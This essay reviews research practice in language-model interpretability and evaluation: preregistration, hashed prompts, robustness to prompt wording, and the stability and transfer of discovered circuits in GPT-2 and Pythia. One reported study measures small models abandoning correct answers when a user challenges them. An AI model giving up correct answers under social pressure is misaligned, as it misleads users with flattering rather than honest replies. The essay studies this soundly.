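In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested whether training a model on maths problems made it worse at following format instructions. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. One version of the training required the answer in a box, and the other required it after four hash marks.

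Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, put an answer after the hash marks in 95% of its responses when asked to. It was then trained on boxed answers in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. This share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of the runs and rose by 2.5 points in the other, seed 85.

These results came from one wording of the request. To test others, Chang and colleagues used 300 problems, the original request, two paraphrases and eleven checkpoints (saved versions of the model). The checkpoints were the starting model and two trained models for each seed. Chang and colleagues report that they fixed all of these choices before generating the responses and replaced nothing after seeing the results.

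| Request | Share using hash marks before training | Change in the other four seeds, in points | Change in seed 85, in points | Accuracy contrast in seed 85, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | −33 to −71 | +2.0 | −5.00 |
| Paraphrase A | 86.7% | −38 to −59 | +11.0 | −1.33 |
| Paraphrase B | 84.3% | −43 to −63 | +10.3 | +1.67 |

With every wording, the same four seeds got worse and seed 85 improved, but the size of the effect varied. Seed 84 lost 71 points with the original request but 41 with paraphrase A.

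The last column measures something else, using a scorer that accepts an answer only in the requested format:

contrast = (accuracy of hash-trained model − accuracy of box-trained model, when asked for hash marks) − (the same difference, when asked for a box).

A positive contrast means that each model tends to do better with the format it was trained on. The average over the five seeds was between 40 and 50 points for every wording, but in seed 85 the contrast changed sign, which may be noise. With 300 problems, −1.33 points is a net difference of four answers and +1.67 is a net difference of five. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the 95% interval for seed 85 extended about 2 points either side of −2.5, and with 300 problems it would extend about 4.2.

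Chang and colleagues limit their claim to two "near-equivalent requests" rather than prompts in general. This limit is right because all three wordings contain "step by step" and "the final answer after". They also point out that the fifteen combinations of seed and wording are repeated measurements of five training pairs, not fifteen replications.

The responses to the original request came from an earlier run, so only the two paraphrases could serve as confirmation templates. The files contain the exact prompts and the list of problems, which would let an outsider repeat the analysis. But the account of the wording check does not mention any public registration, so readers have to trust the researchers about the order of events.

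### What a hashed prompt verifies

The prompts in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) are easier to check. The two researchers, who work at the company PointFive, gave coding agents (models that edit files and run tests) 18 versions of each prompt. The baseline describes a bug, names the file to change and gives the tests to pass. Other versions add a clause, such as "Develop several distinct approaches to this fix". The main outcome was how many reasoning tokens (the text a model produces while working out what to do) the agents used compared with the baseline.

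For one task, the paper prints every version in full beside the start of its hash. A script compared these hashes with those in the run log. An outsider can therefore confirm that a sentence in the paper matches the one in the log exactly, including punctuation.

A matching hash doesn't show when the researchers wrote a sentence, how many others they tried first, or whether two prompts pose the same task. Two of the 18 versions of the printed task have identical text, and therefore the same hash, because both keep only the description of the bug. Yet Weinberger and Hozez classify one as preserving the baseline's meaning and the other as deliberately breaking it.

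They saved their hypotheses, metrics and decision rules in their own repository before looking at any benchmark results. The hypotheses are numbered H1 to H8 and H12 to H17, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The gap may be harmless, but a reader with only the final list can't tell whether the team dropped three hypotheses.

For each model, the researchers picked the three clauses that had increased reasoning the most on 16 development tasks, froze the selection, and reran those clauses on eight new tasks. The request for several approaches raised reasoning to between 2.4 and 7.4 times the baseline on all six models. A clause telling the agent to ask no questions had also been selected because it appeared to increase reasoning, but this effect did not replicate on the new tasks, where reasoning was 1.00 times the baseline.

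Testing new tasks couldn't show whether the effect depended on the exact wording of a clause, so the researchers registered a separate test with four paraphrases of each of three clauses. Every paraphrase increased reasoning on every model tested, while neutral text of the same length left it between 0.96 and 1.05 times the baseline. The wording still affected the size of the increase. A concise request for several approaches raised reasoning to 3.0 times the baseline, and a verbose one raised it to 6.7 times.

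Hashes and registration do not reveal mistakes in the write-up. Weinberger and Hozez say that the increase appeared in all 12 combinations of clause and model, but three clauses and three models make nine. The design they describe for this test and an accompanying test of repeated runs requires 2,214 runs, but they report attempting 2,106. Readers can investigate these discrepancies because the raw logs are public, a benefit separate from that of fixing the prompts early.

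### Changing a rule after a failed check

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) is a benchmark for deciding whether an estimate about a model's internals is good enough to act on, for example when choosing which attention heads to remove from GPT-2 small. Each task fixes the test cases, the allowed interventions and the scoring before anyone compares methods. An eligibility rule, the "clean stop gate", first checks that the unedited model can do the task.

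Some methods predicted the effects of removing heads more accurately but did not reliably choose better heads to remove. A researcher free to pick between the two scores after seeing the results could have reported either method as better.

A gate also creates a problem when the model fails it. Suppose a study of the six heads requires the intact model to reach 95% accuracy, and it reaches 93%. The researcher stops the run, then writes a new eligibility rule that keeps only the prompts the model answers correctly.

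Revising the rule after a failed result can be legitimate if nobody has yet seen what removing the heads does, and if the paper reports the old rule, the failed result and the new rule. A researcher who has already seen the effects of removal could choose a rule that keeps the favourable prompts, so the new test would be exploratory.

Even a legitimate revision narrows the claim to prompts that the model gets right. Those prompts tend to start with a larger logit difference, so the researcher should again compare the drop with the drop from random sets of heads.

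Other revisions give a researcher less influence over the result. In a later experiment on harder coding tasks, Weinberger and Hozez raised their spending limit from $250 to $300 before evaluating which runs had succeeded, and publicly recorded the reason. They could not have predicted from the cost of the runs which condition the extra money would favour.

### Labels for each analysis

Few studies are entirely confirmatory, so readers need to know which analyses were planned. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) uses the labels "exploratory" and "post hoc" for analyses that were not preregistered, and lists the status of every analysis in an appendix. The paper tests whether a model computes an intermediate value before writing it. In a typical problem, the model has to work out *b* from two digits and then use *b* to find *a*.

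One registered check passed. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote *b*, Shalev Merin replaced the part of its activations that seemed to represent *b* with the same part from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's *b* in 61% of pairs, while replacing a random part never had this effect. To pass, the difference had to be at least 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval above zero. But Shalev Merin concedes that success was almost guaranteed, because *b* was the next token.

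Another registered check failed. If the model computes a sum in addition problems and a difference in subtraction problems, a probe should read each result more accurately in the problems that require it. The measured accuracy advantage was only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the pass mark, even though the model usually went on to write *b* correctly.

An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because probes could read even random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, which left almost no room for the right operation to do better. Shalev Merin designed a new measure based on how much of the variation in the activations each value explains. The pass mark of 0.30 came from 420 simulations in which a model only mixed its inputs, none of which scored above 0.19. Merin then froze the measure and tested it on problems and a model that had not been used to design it.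 The scores in the two tests were 0.65 and 0.48, both above the pass mark.

This is a reasonable way to recover from a failed check, because the same data were not used both to choose the new measure and to confirm it. Shalev Merin also switched to Mistral-7B after a smaller Qwen model intended as a control reached an accuracy of 0.78, below the 0.80 the plan required, and another then failed a pilot. The measure was already fixed, which limited the room for favourable choices. An ordered list of reserve models, fixed in advance, would also have removed the choice of replacement.

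Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, compared two ways of challenging a model's answer. They chose this comparison after seeing provisional scores from a simple text match, but before a judge model produced the final ones. The judge changed only 170 of the 792 labels, so the provisional scores already showed much of the result. Calling the comparison preregistered would therefore overstate its independence, although it stayed significant after a correction for all six possible comparisons.

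*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) also identifies analyses that predate the registration. The paper tests whether an explanation of a model's internal feature can score highly even if the scorer ignores the explanation. One rule that ignores the explanation always predicts that the feature is active on the middle token of a text snippet, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activity. The best single position, chosen after the results were known, reached 0.760. Because the second figure is labelled post hoc, readers can see that choosing the position afterwards added only 0.028.

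### A template effect that vanished

Aamir and Bin Adil also describe what could have happened without a confirmatory test. They asked small models trivia questions, challenged each answer with one of four fixed sentences and recorded the second answer. They counted how often a model "abandoned" an initially correct answer, meaning it withdrew the answer without giving another.

In a pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, all five abandonments followed the social challenge ("Everyone I've asked says that's wrong. Could you double-check?"), but this pattern disappeared with more questions. It had seemed plausible because a request to double-check might prompt the model to reply that it can't verify facts. In Llama-3.2-1B, abandonment was most common after the simple challenge, which ends "Are you sure?"

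| Challenge | Qwen, pilot | Qwen, full run | Llama, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 5 of 24 | 2 of 159 | 6 of 164 |
| Simple | 0 of 24 | 4 of 159 | 24 of 164 |
| Authoritative | 0 of 24 | 3 of 159 | 12 of 164 |
| Emotional | 0 of 24 | 0 of 159 | 12 of 164 |

The pilot result looked strong by the usual standard. If five abandonments fell at random among the 96 episodes, all five would follow the social challenge only 0.07% of the time. The chance that all five would follow any one of the four templates is 0.28%. But that figure doesn't account for other patterns the researchers might have noticed, such as a concentration of wrong answers instead of abandonments.

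Aamir and Bin Adil attribute the pilot pattern to noise, but noise may not be the whole explanation. If the two sets of episodes differed only by chance, a fall from 5 in 24 to 2 in 159 would occur only about once in 2,000 times. The model always chose its most probable token, so identical questions should have produced identical replies. The questions or the grading may have changed between the two runs. Either way, a paper based on the pilot would have reported an effect of wording that the next run didn't reproduce.

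The full run was also limited to one template for each kind of pressure, so it tested "emotional pressure" with a single sentence about being upset. The paraphrases that Weinberger and Hozez wrote for each clause would have helped to separate the effect of the kind of pressure from the effect of its wording.

A fixed pass mark prevented another doubtful claim. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in the activations that predicts whether the model will switch to a wrong answer. The direction's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen switch above a randomly chosen case where the model kept its answer, so guessing would score 0.5. In the pilot, the direction scored 0.81 on the same episodes the researchers had used to compute it. It scored about 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation.

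With the full data, Qwen's best score on left-out questions was 0.582, slightly above the 0.574 threshold the researchers had derived from shuffled labels. A researcher without a plan could have reported this as a weak but real direction. Their registered pass mark was 0.70, so they reported a failure and didn't test whether removing the direction changes the model's behaviour.

### Private commits and missing studies

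Aamir and Bin Adil list four commits (saved snapshots of a project in a version-control system such as Git) to establish when they did each step. The commit descriptions cover the code with the pilot, the main Qwen run, a statistical test and the Llama run. None mentions the plan, so an outsider can't tell from the list alone when the researchers set the pass mark of 0.70.

Even a commit labelled "plan" would be limited evidence if it stayed private until publication. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents and history, but the researcher can change the date, which comes from their computer, and rebuild the whole history before making it public. They could also save five plans and publish only the one that matched the results.

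A private commit is still useful to the team because it stops people from misremembering what they intended. To make it useful to outsiders, the researcher can post the commit's identifier, like the hash of a prompt file, on a public site before the run. A public registration adds a record that others can find even if the study is never published.

Public registration would help readers look for unpublished studies, which matters because every study described here was published. Suppose 40 teams each privately write a plan to test whether a certain attention head matters on new wordings, and in fact it doesn't. At the 5% significance level, an average of two teams will find an effect by chance. If only those two publish, both papers can truthfully say that the plan came first, and readers will see two confirmations. If all 40 plans had been registered publicly, readers could at least search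 for the other 38.

We can't estimate from a handful of published reports how often an effect survives a change of wording. Their authors disclosed several failures, which makes these papers more credible but gives no information about any teams that fixed their wordings, got a disappointing result and didn't publish it.

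## Comparisons of model internals across templates

A model can get the same score with two templates while producing its answers in different ways. Researchers can check for this with a structural comparison or a transfer test. A structural comparison checks whether the same parts of the model, known as a circuit, are found with both templates. A transfer test measures how well the circuit found with one template does the task with the other. Circuits with few parts in common sometimes transfer well, and much of the disagreement about templates and circuits is over what to conclude when they do.

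### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Researchers usually record a circuit as a set of edges, where an edge is a connection that lets one component read what an earlier one has written. They measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them.

Suppose the prompts about Mary and John give one four-edge circuit when Mary's name comes first and another when John's name comes first. If the circuits share two edges, they have six distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 2/6, or about 0.33. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no shared edges score 0.

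The index can make the overlap look smaller than it is. In the example, half of each circuit also appears in the other, but J is a third. If a circuit of 20 edges lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, J is 0.2. Two sets chosen at random, each containing a share p of the model's edges, have an expected index of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03 when p is 5% and 0.11 when p is 20%.

### Circuits that change without a new template

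Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how stable circuits are. They used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much patching each edge would change the output, because patching thousands of edges one at a time is slow. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), paraphrasing the prompts in that study could produce a dramatically different circuit, even when a person would judge the task to be the same. The circuit also changed when the researchers drew new prompts from the same distribution. A comparison of templates therefore needs several circuits from each template as a baseline, just as a comparison of scores needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

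Wu and colleagues traced part of this instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges. The method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the output score changes with the activation on an edge. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the activation during that step, and adds up the products.

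Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the gradient is 1 but the activation doesn't change. In the second, the activation rises by 1 but the gradient is 0. The change in the activation never affects the output, and CEAP gives the edge a score of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. EAP-IG gives it 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and might include it in the circuit.

Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG by finding circuits on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts and measuring their overlap, analysing each template separately. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks, the CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. Some of the variation between circuits therefore comes from the discovery method rather than the wording.

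### Two groups of agreement circuits

Circuits still differed between templates with the better method. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task in various templates and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. One task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. They also report template-dependent circuits for IOI, and for both tasks in Pythia-160M.

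Grammar might explain the split. Noise can't easily explain it, since prompts within a group gave similar circuits. The agreement templates use fifteen sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. In some, such as "The book next to the tables", the model has to carry the subject's number past another noun. In six of the fifteen, such as "The teachers the parent", the last word is itself the subject of the coming verb. The number information is then already at the position where the model predicts the verb, so no attention head has to move it there. A difference like this could divide the templates into groups even if wording itself had no effect on the circuits.

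Another weakness of the IOI comparison is that the GPT-2 small circuits don't fully account for how the model does the task. The researchers meant to compare circuits large enough for the average unfaithfulness to fall below 0.2. Unfaithfulness is the distance between faithfulness and 1, so at 0.2 a circuit produces 80% or 120% of the full model's effect. On IOI, the average for GPT-2 small stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges. The average is also a rough guide, because unfaithfulness becomes very large on prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero. On one agreement prompt, it rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit.

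Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a circuit from one prompt had the wrong effect on another. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

| What produces the answer | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The circuit found on the same prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
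| The circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The model preferred the wrong verb form after "The teachers the parent" when run with the circuit from the sentence about senators. The circuit from the teachers sentence kept most of the preference for the right form on the senators sentence, although J was only 0.13. A low J is therefore not enough to determine whether a circuit will transfer. One pair of prompts is too few to estimate how often transfer fails, and these two also differ in the position of the subject.

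Wu and colleagues conclude from the template groups that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because people can express a task in countless templates and different templates activate different circuits. They add that nobody can reliably predict how steering a task circuit will affect the model on an unfamiliar template.

However, many templates could share a few circuits. The agreement templates produced only two groups in GPT-2 small. If new templates kept falling into the same two groups, describing both circuits would give a fairly complete account. The warning about steering is harder to dismiss. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates use the same circuit, so an intervention tested on one group could fail without warning on an unseen template.

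They also checked whether models trained to keep most of their weights at zero use one circuit for all templates. In a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average J between templates was 0.31 for a sparse model and 0.37 for an ordinary model with a similar training result. In a task about the Python keywords "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 for both. The sparse models therefore still used different circuits for different templates. But the overlap was well above chance, which would give a J of about 0.03 because each circuit contained only about 5% of the edges. At a J of 0.39, two circuits of equal size share 56% of their edges. The near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small therefore does not hold for every model and task.

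### Name order and the signals reaching one head

Franco and colleagues distinguished changes in surface wording from changes in name order. They combined 15 surface wordings of the IOI prompt with both name orders, ABBA and BABA, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the components that directly favour the right name and doesn't use patching. When an attention head attends from one word to another, ACC++ lists what every earlier component contributed to that attention. It then removes the largest contributions from the calculation until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and ACC++ repeats the process for the components that produced them. Each edge in the resulting circuit includes the direction in the activations that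 carries the signal, so two prompts can use the same pair of heads and still have different edges.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed one cluster for ABBA and one for BABA, with no clear grouping by wording within either. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters, grouped by wording. A researcher who tested 15 ABBA wordings on GPT-2 small would find much the same circuit each time and could easily overlook the BABA circuit. On Pythia-160M, a researcher who tested both name orders with a single wording would miss much of the variation. The hypothetical registration given earlier for the six heads includes both orders in each template and averages over them. For GPT-2 small, it would be better to report each order separately as well.

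The clearest difference involved head 9 in layer 9, written (9,9), a name mover that copies the answer in both orders. Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit from each cluster and compared the signals that this head received at the word "to". The signals had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer, Kelly, is the second name in the opening pair. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head (9,9) attends to that name because of the feature. The feature can't pick out the right answer in an ABBA prompt such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the answer, Justin, comes first. On ABBA prompts, the head receives more general cues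 about sentence structure and repetition.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the difference between the signals. A language model wrote each description, and a judge model tested whether it fitted contexts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive. The cosine comparison doesn't depend on the descriptions, but it covers only one representative circuit from each cluster. Franco and colleagues also did not test whether a circuit from ABBA prompts works on BABA prompts.

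Translating the prompts gave a similar result on a larger scale. In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Circuits for different languages largely shared components, but the signals were often specific to a language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between circuit distance and syntactic distance, but this is weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs. Whether two prompts use the same mechanism depends here on whether we compare heads or signals, and an index based on heads alone would miss differences in the signals those heads receive.

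### Different edges that do the same work

Circuits that differ in structure may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt lists five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and the model should then produce the target. They kept the template fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition with words drawn from all four. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

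Their discovery method, ACDC, goes through the edges in turn and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. They then compared the edges and tested every circuit on all five conditions:

| Model | J, same condition | J, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
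| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from different bands have an overlap index of 0.37, and three circuits extracted from the same band overlap only slightly more. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band would not see this and might report that the model has special circuits for rare and common words. The difference in overlap is small but statistically reliable in all five models, so the band does influence which edges ACDC selects, though it has little effect on how well the circuits work.

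Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization and attribute it to redundancy. Suppose two routes through a model can each carry the target word. ACDC can remove an edge from one route without harm while the other is intact, but it then can't remove the remaining route. A slight difference in the prompts can determine which route it cuts. Two circuits may therefore differ by a whole route even though the model can use both routes on every prompt.

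The shared edges support this account. Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, and the share was lowest in the largest model. Edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear every time would discard many useful edges, because redundant routes appear in some extractions but not others. A majority rule may describe a circuit better than a single extraction or the strict intersection.

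In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words, a weak transfer that isn't visible in the table's averages. The researchers plausibly suggest that the rare-word circuits transfer better because they are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. A researcher testing transfer between templates should report both directions.

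Another of their tests deserves less weight. Makou and colleagues set out to add the edges unique to one condition to the core found in all five. They compared the gains with

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition.

In Pythia-1.4B the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 points, an efficiency of 97%. But in every model, the gain on the circuit's own condition matches the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. Elsewhere the researchers report that edges unique to one condition close almost none of that gap. The test therefore probably added every edge outside the core, including edges found in three or four conditions, which should help on the other conditions too. This problem doesn't affect the whole-circuit accuracies in the table.

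They also copied activations at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. This worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the activations may already contain the answer, so the test is better evidence about whether the model stores answers in a common format than about whether it computes them in the same way.

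### Testing edges or whole components

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections the researcher leaves unchanged. Suppose a head sends its output to three later heads, but the circuit includes only one of these connections. An edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and replaces the values passed through the other two. A source-level evaluation keeps all three, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

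Makou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the core, the set of edges found in all five conditions, at both edge level and source level. Depending on the model, accuracy was 12% to 62% at edge level and 51% to 99% at source level. The difference reached 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect at source level, because unselected connections supply what it lacks.

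A circuit found on one template might pass a source-level test on another only by using connections that its discoverers never identified. Wang and colleagues kept or switched off whole heads when they tested the IOI circuit, and the registration for the six heads uses the same method. This method can support a claim that the heads matter, but it can't show that they are connected in the same way on every template.

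### Could the test detect a real difference?

High transfer would mean little if the test always produced it. Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control in which they knew two conditions used different mechanisms. They trained ten small models on prompts that begin with one of two cues. With one cue, the model has to find the earlier occurrence of a query word and copy the word that followed it. With the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

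Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers switched off either the attention heads or the MLPs (the processing blocks between attention layers) in all but the first layer. In six of the seven models, this damaged one rule and left the other intact, which confirmed that the rules used separate routes. When the discovery method was applied to those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average J of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had an average of 0.21. Circuits were almost perfectly accurate on their own rule but 58% accurate on the other. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

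So the test can detect a large difference in mechanism. Franco and colleagues found a much finer difference in head (9,9), which does the same job on ABBA and BABA prompts but receives different signals. Makou and colleagues treat an edge as a connection between two components, whatever signal it carries, so their method could count the ABBA and BABA signals as one edge. They state that they did not test for specialization at the level of features inside a component.

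In one side experiment, which comes closer to a change of template, they removed the ten distracting words from the copying prompts and extracted new circuits from Pythia-160M. The average J between long-prompt and short-prompt circuits was 0.54. On short prompts, the long-prompt circuit scored 88.9%, while the short-prompt circuit scored 82.7%. This suggests that phantom specialization can extend to the layout of a prompt, at least for simple copying.

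### An agreement circuit on new sentence structures

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested one circuit on several templates instead of finding a new circuit for each template and comparing them. They studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, using prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". Their final circuit has one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. Ten neurons register whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

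To measure necessity, the researchers replaced the circuit's activations with their averages and recorded how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. To measure sufficiency, they inserted the activations from the sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. A sufficiency of 100% would mean the insertion had the same effect as changing the subject itself.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
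|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase ("to the cabinet"), used to find the circuit | 78% | 83% |
| With a clause whose subject is the main noun | 86% | 89% |
| With a clause whose object is the main noun | 76% | 80% |
| With nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues made several judgement calls while building the circuit, but they built it on prepositional-phrase sentences, so the other rows are a reasonably fair test of it. For those rows, they recomputed the average activations from each set of sentences. The necessity results therefore show that the same parts matter in each structure, but not that the parts hold interchangeable values.

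In a separate test, inserting the circuit's activations from one template into another generally controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Activations from the simplest sentences had only a weak effect in the other templates, although transfer in the opposite direction worked. This may be because the subject stands directly before the verb in the simplest sentences, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's number past other words. The experiment that produced two groups in GPT-2 small used similar agreement templates.

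The circuit also failed on templates with an adverb added at the end, much like changing "The key to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinet probably". The adverb hardly changes the task for a reader, and "is" is still correct. Few people would have predicted that the circuit would work with a relative clause but fail with one adverb. A wording set limited to the structures in the table would have missed the failure.

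The mechanism also includes more than the 18 neurons and one head. Yao and colleagues point out that at least one other head carries some information about number. Early in training, when the model was already good at agreement, two other heads carried most of this information. The leading head also varied across ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points. Models can evidently use different parts to do the same task, even when the template stays the same.

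This experiment and the one by Wu and colleagues give different impressions partly because of their designs. Researchers who look for one compact route and then test it on other templates will notice what the templates have in common, while those who find a new circuit for each prompt and compare thousands of edges will notice the differences. Both descriptions could be true of a single model that has a main route common to the templates and many side connections that vary with the template.

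### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Wu and colleagues infer from low overlap that models use different circuits for different templates, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. Makou and colleagues argue that low overlap is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. These positions are compatible so far, because Makou and colleagues varied word frequency within a fixed template, while the agreement templates change the position of the subject. The teams also used different discovery methods, which affects the overlap. On the copying task, the circuits that ACDC and EAP-IG found for the same model and condition overlapped with an average J between 0.28 and 0.60.

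A full transfer test across templates is still missing. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a researcher could use the 15 wordings in both name orders and extract three circuits from each of the 30 templates with a single method. Testing all 90 circuits on every template, at edge level, would take 2,700 evaluations. This should be feasible, since Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for models up to eleven times as large. The three circuits per template would provide a baseline for noise.

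| Overlap between templates, compared with the same template | Transfer between templates | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | High | The templates use one circuit |
| Lower | High | Different edges do the same work |
| Lower | Low | The templates depend on different circuits |

An agreement experiment would need several wordings for each position of the subject. If transfer failed only when the subject moved, grammar would explain the groups better than wording would. The existing positive control had two very different routes, so a control should also include a subtler difference, such as one head that receives two kinds of signal.

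Even if transfer between ABBA and BABA is high, head (9,9) may use different cues in the two templates. To test this, the researcher could copy the signals that reach the head at the word "to" from a BABA prompt into an ABBA prompt. If those signals encode "second item in the pair", the head should attend to the second name, which is the wrong answer in ABBA. If the signals are interchangeable, the head should still attend to the correct name. This check is worth adding because a circuit can work on prompts where it should fail according to the explanation of how it works.

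It is quite possible that circuits will transfer within a few groups of templates but not between them. The researcher could then keep adding templates written without reference to the groups. If the new templates almost always fit an existing group, a complete account of the task would look feasible, with one circuit for each group. If new groups kept appearing, the doubts of Wu and colleagues would be much better supported.

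## What agreement across templates shows about a mechanism

Suppose the study of the six heads in GPT-2 small goes as well as it could. On all five confirmation templates, removing the heads lowers the logit difference more than removing random heads does. The researcher might now want to make any of four claims, from the modest one that the behaviour recurs to the ambitious one that they have explained it:

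| Claim | What agreement across templates adds | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour recurs: GPT-2 small names the recipient in every wording | Direct evidence, for wordings like those tested | More templates, chosen without regard to results |
| The same parts matter: the six heads contribute on every template | Evidence that the heads aren't specific to the discovery sentence | Removal on each template, compared with random heads |
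| The parts do the same work: each head passes on the same information | Little, because a head can matter for different reasons | Swapping the signals between templates |
| The explanation is right: the heads find the repeated name and suppress it | Very little, unless a template could have exposed a mistake | Templates where the explanation and a rival imply different results |

Five passes are good evidence that the six heads matter in sentences like the ones tested, but weaker evidence about what the heads do. Head (9,9), for example, copies the right name in both name orders, but Franco and colleagues found that it responds to different signals in each.

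### How far five templates reach

Even the claim that the heads matter usually covers more sentences than the researcher tested. Suppose the templates are random draws from a large collection, and a share f of that collection would fail the test. The chance that k templates all pass is then (1 − f)^k. The 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

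A similar calculation gives the limit when one template fails:

| Templates tested | Upper limit if all pass | Upper limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

The heads could pass five times out of five and still fail on nearly half of the collection. The invented registration also accepts four passes out of five, which would be compatible with failure on two thirds of the collection.

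These limits don't apply to five sentences a researcher made up, because they weren't drawn at random from a larger collection. To use the formula, the researcher first has to build such a collection. Twelve openings, ten verbs, five places to put the location and two name orders would give 1,200 templates, and testing 59 random ones on GPT-2 small would take little compute. The limit would then apply only to those 1,200 templates. If none of them ended in an adverb, 59 passes would not rule out the kind of failure Yao and colleagues found when they added one.

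Researchers can also hand-pick templates on which the claim seems likely to fail. A pass on one of these may be stronger evidence than several passes on easy templates, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage of templates on which the claim holds.

### Flaws that every template shares

Testing more templates doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when its prompt contains a document it may have seen in training. They recorded the model's activations with and without the document, and trained a classifier to judge from the difference whether the document was in the training data. On their measure, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

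The test was repeated on three models with four templates, which introduced the document with different labels, such as "Context", "Document" or "Reference information". On Mistral-7B the score stayed between 0.83 and 0.86, and its standard deviation across templates was below 0.02 on all three models. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how the prompt introduces the document.

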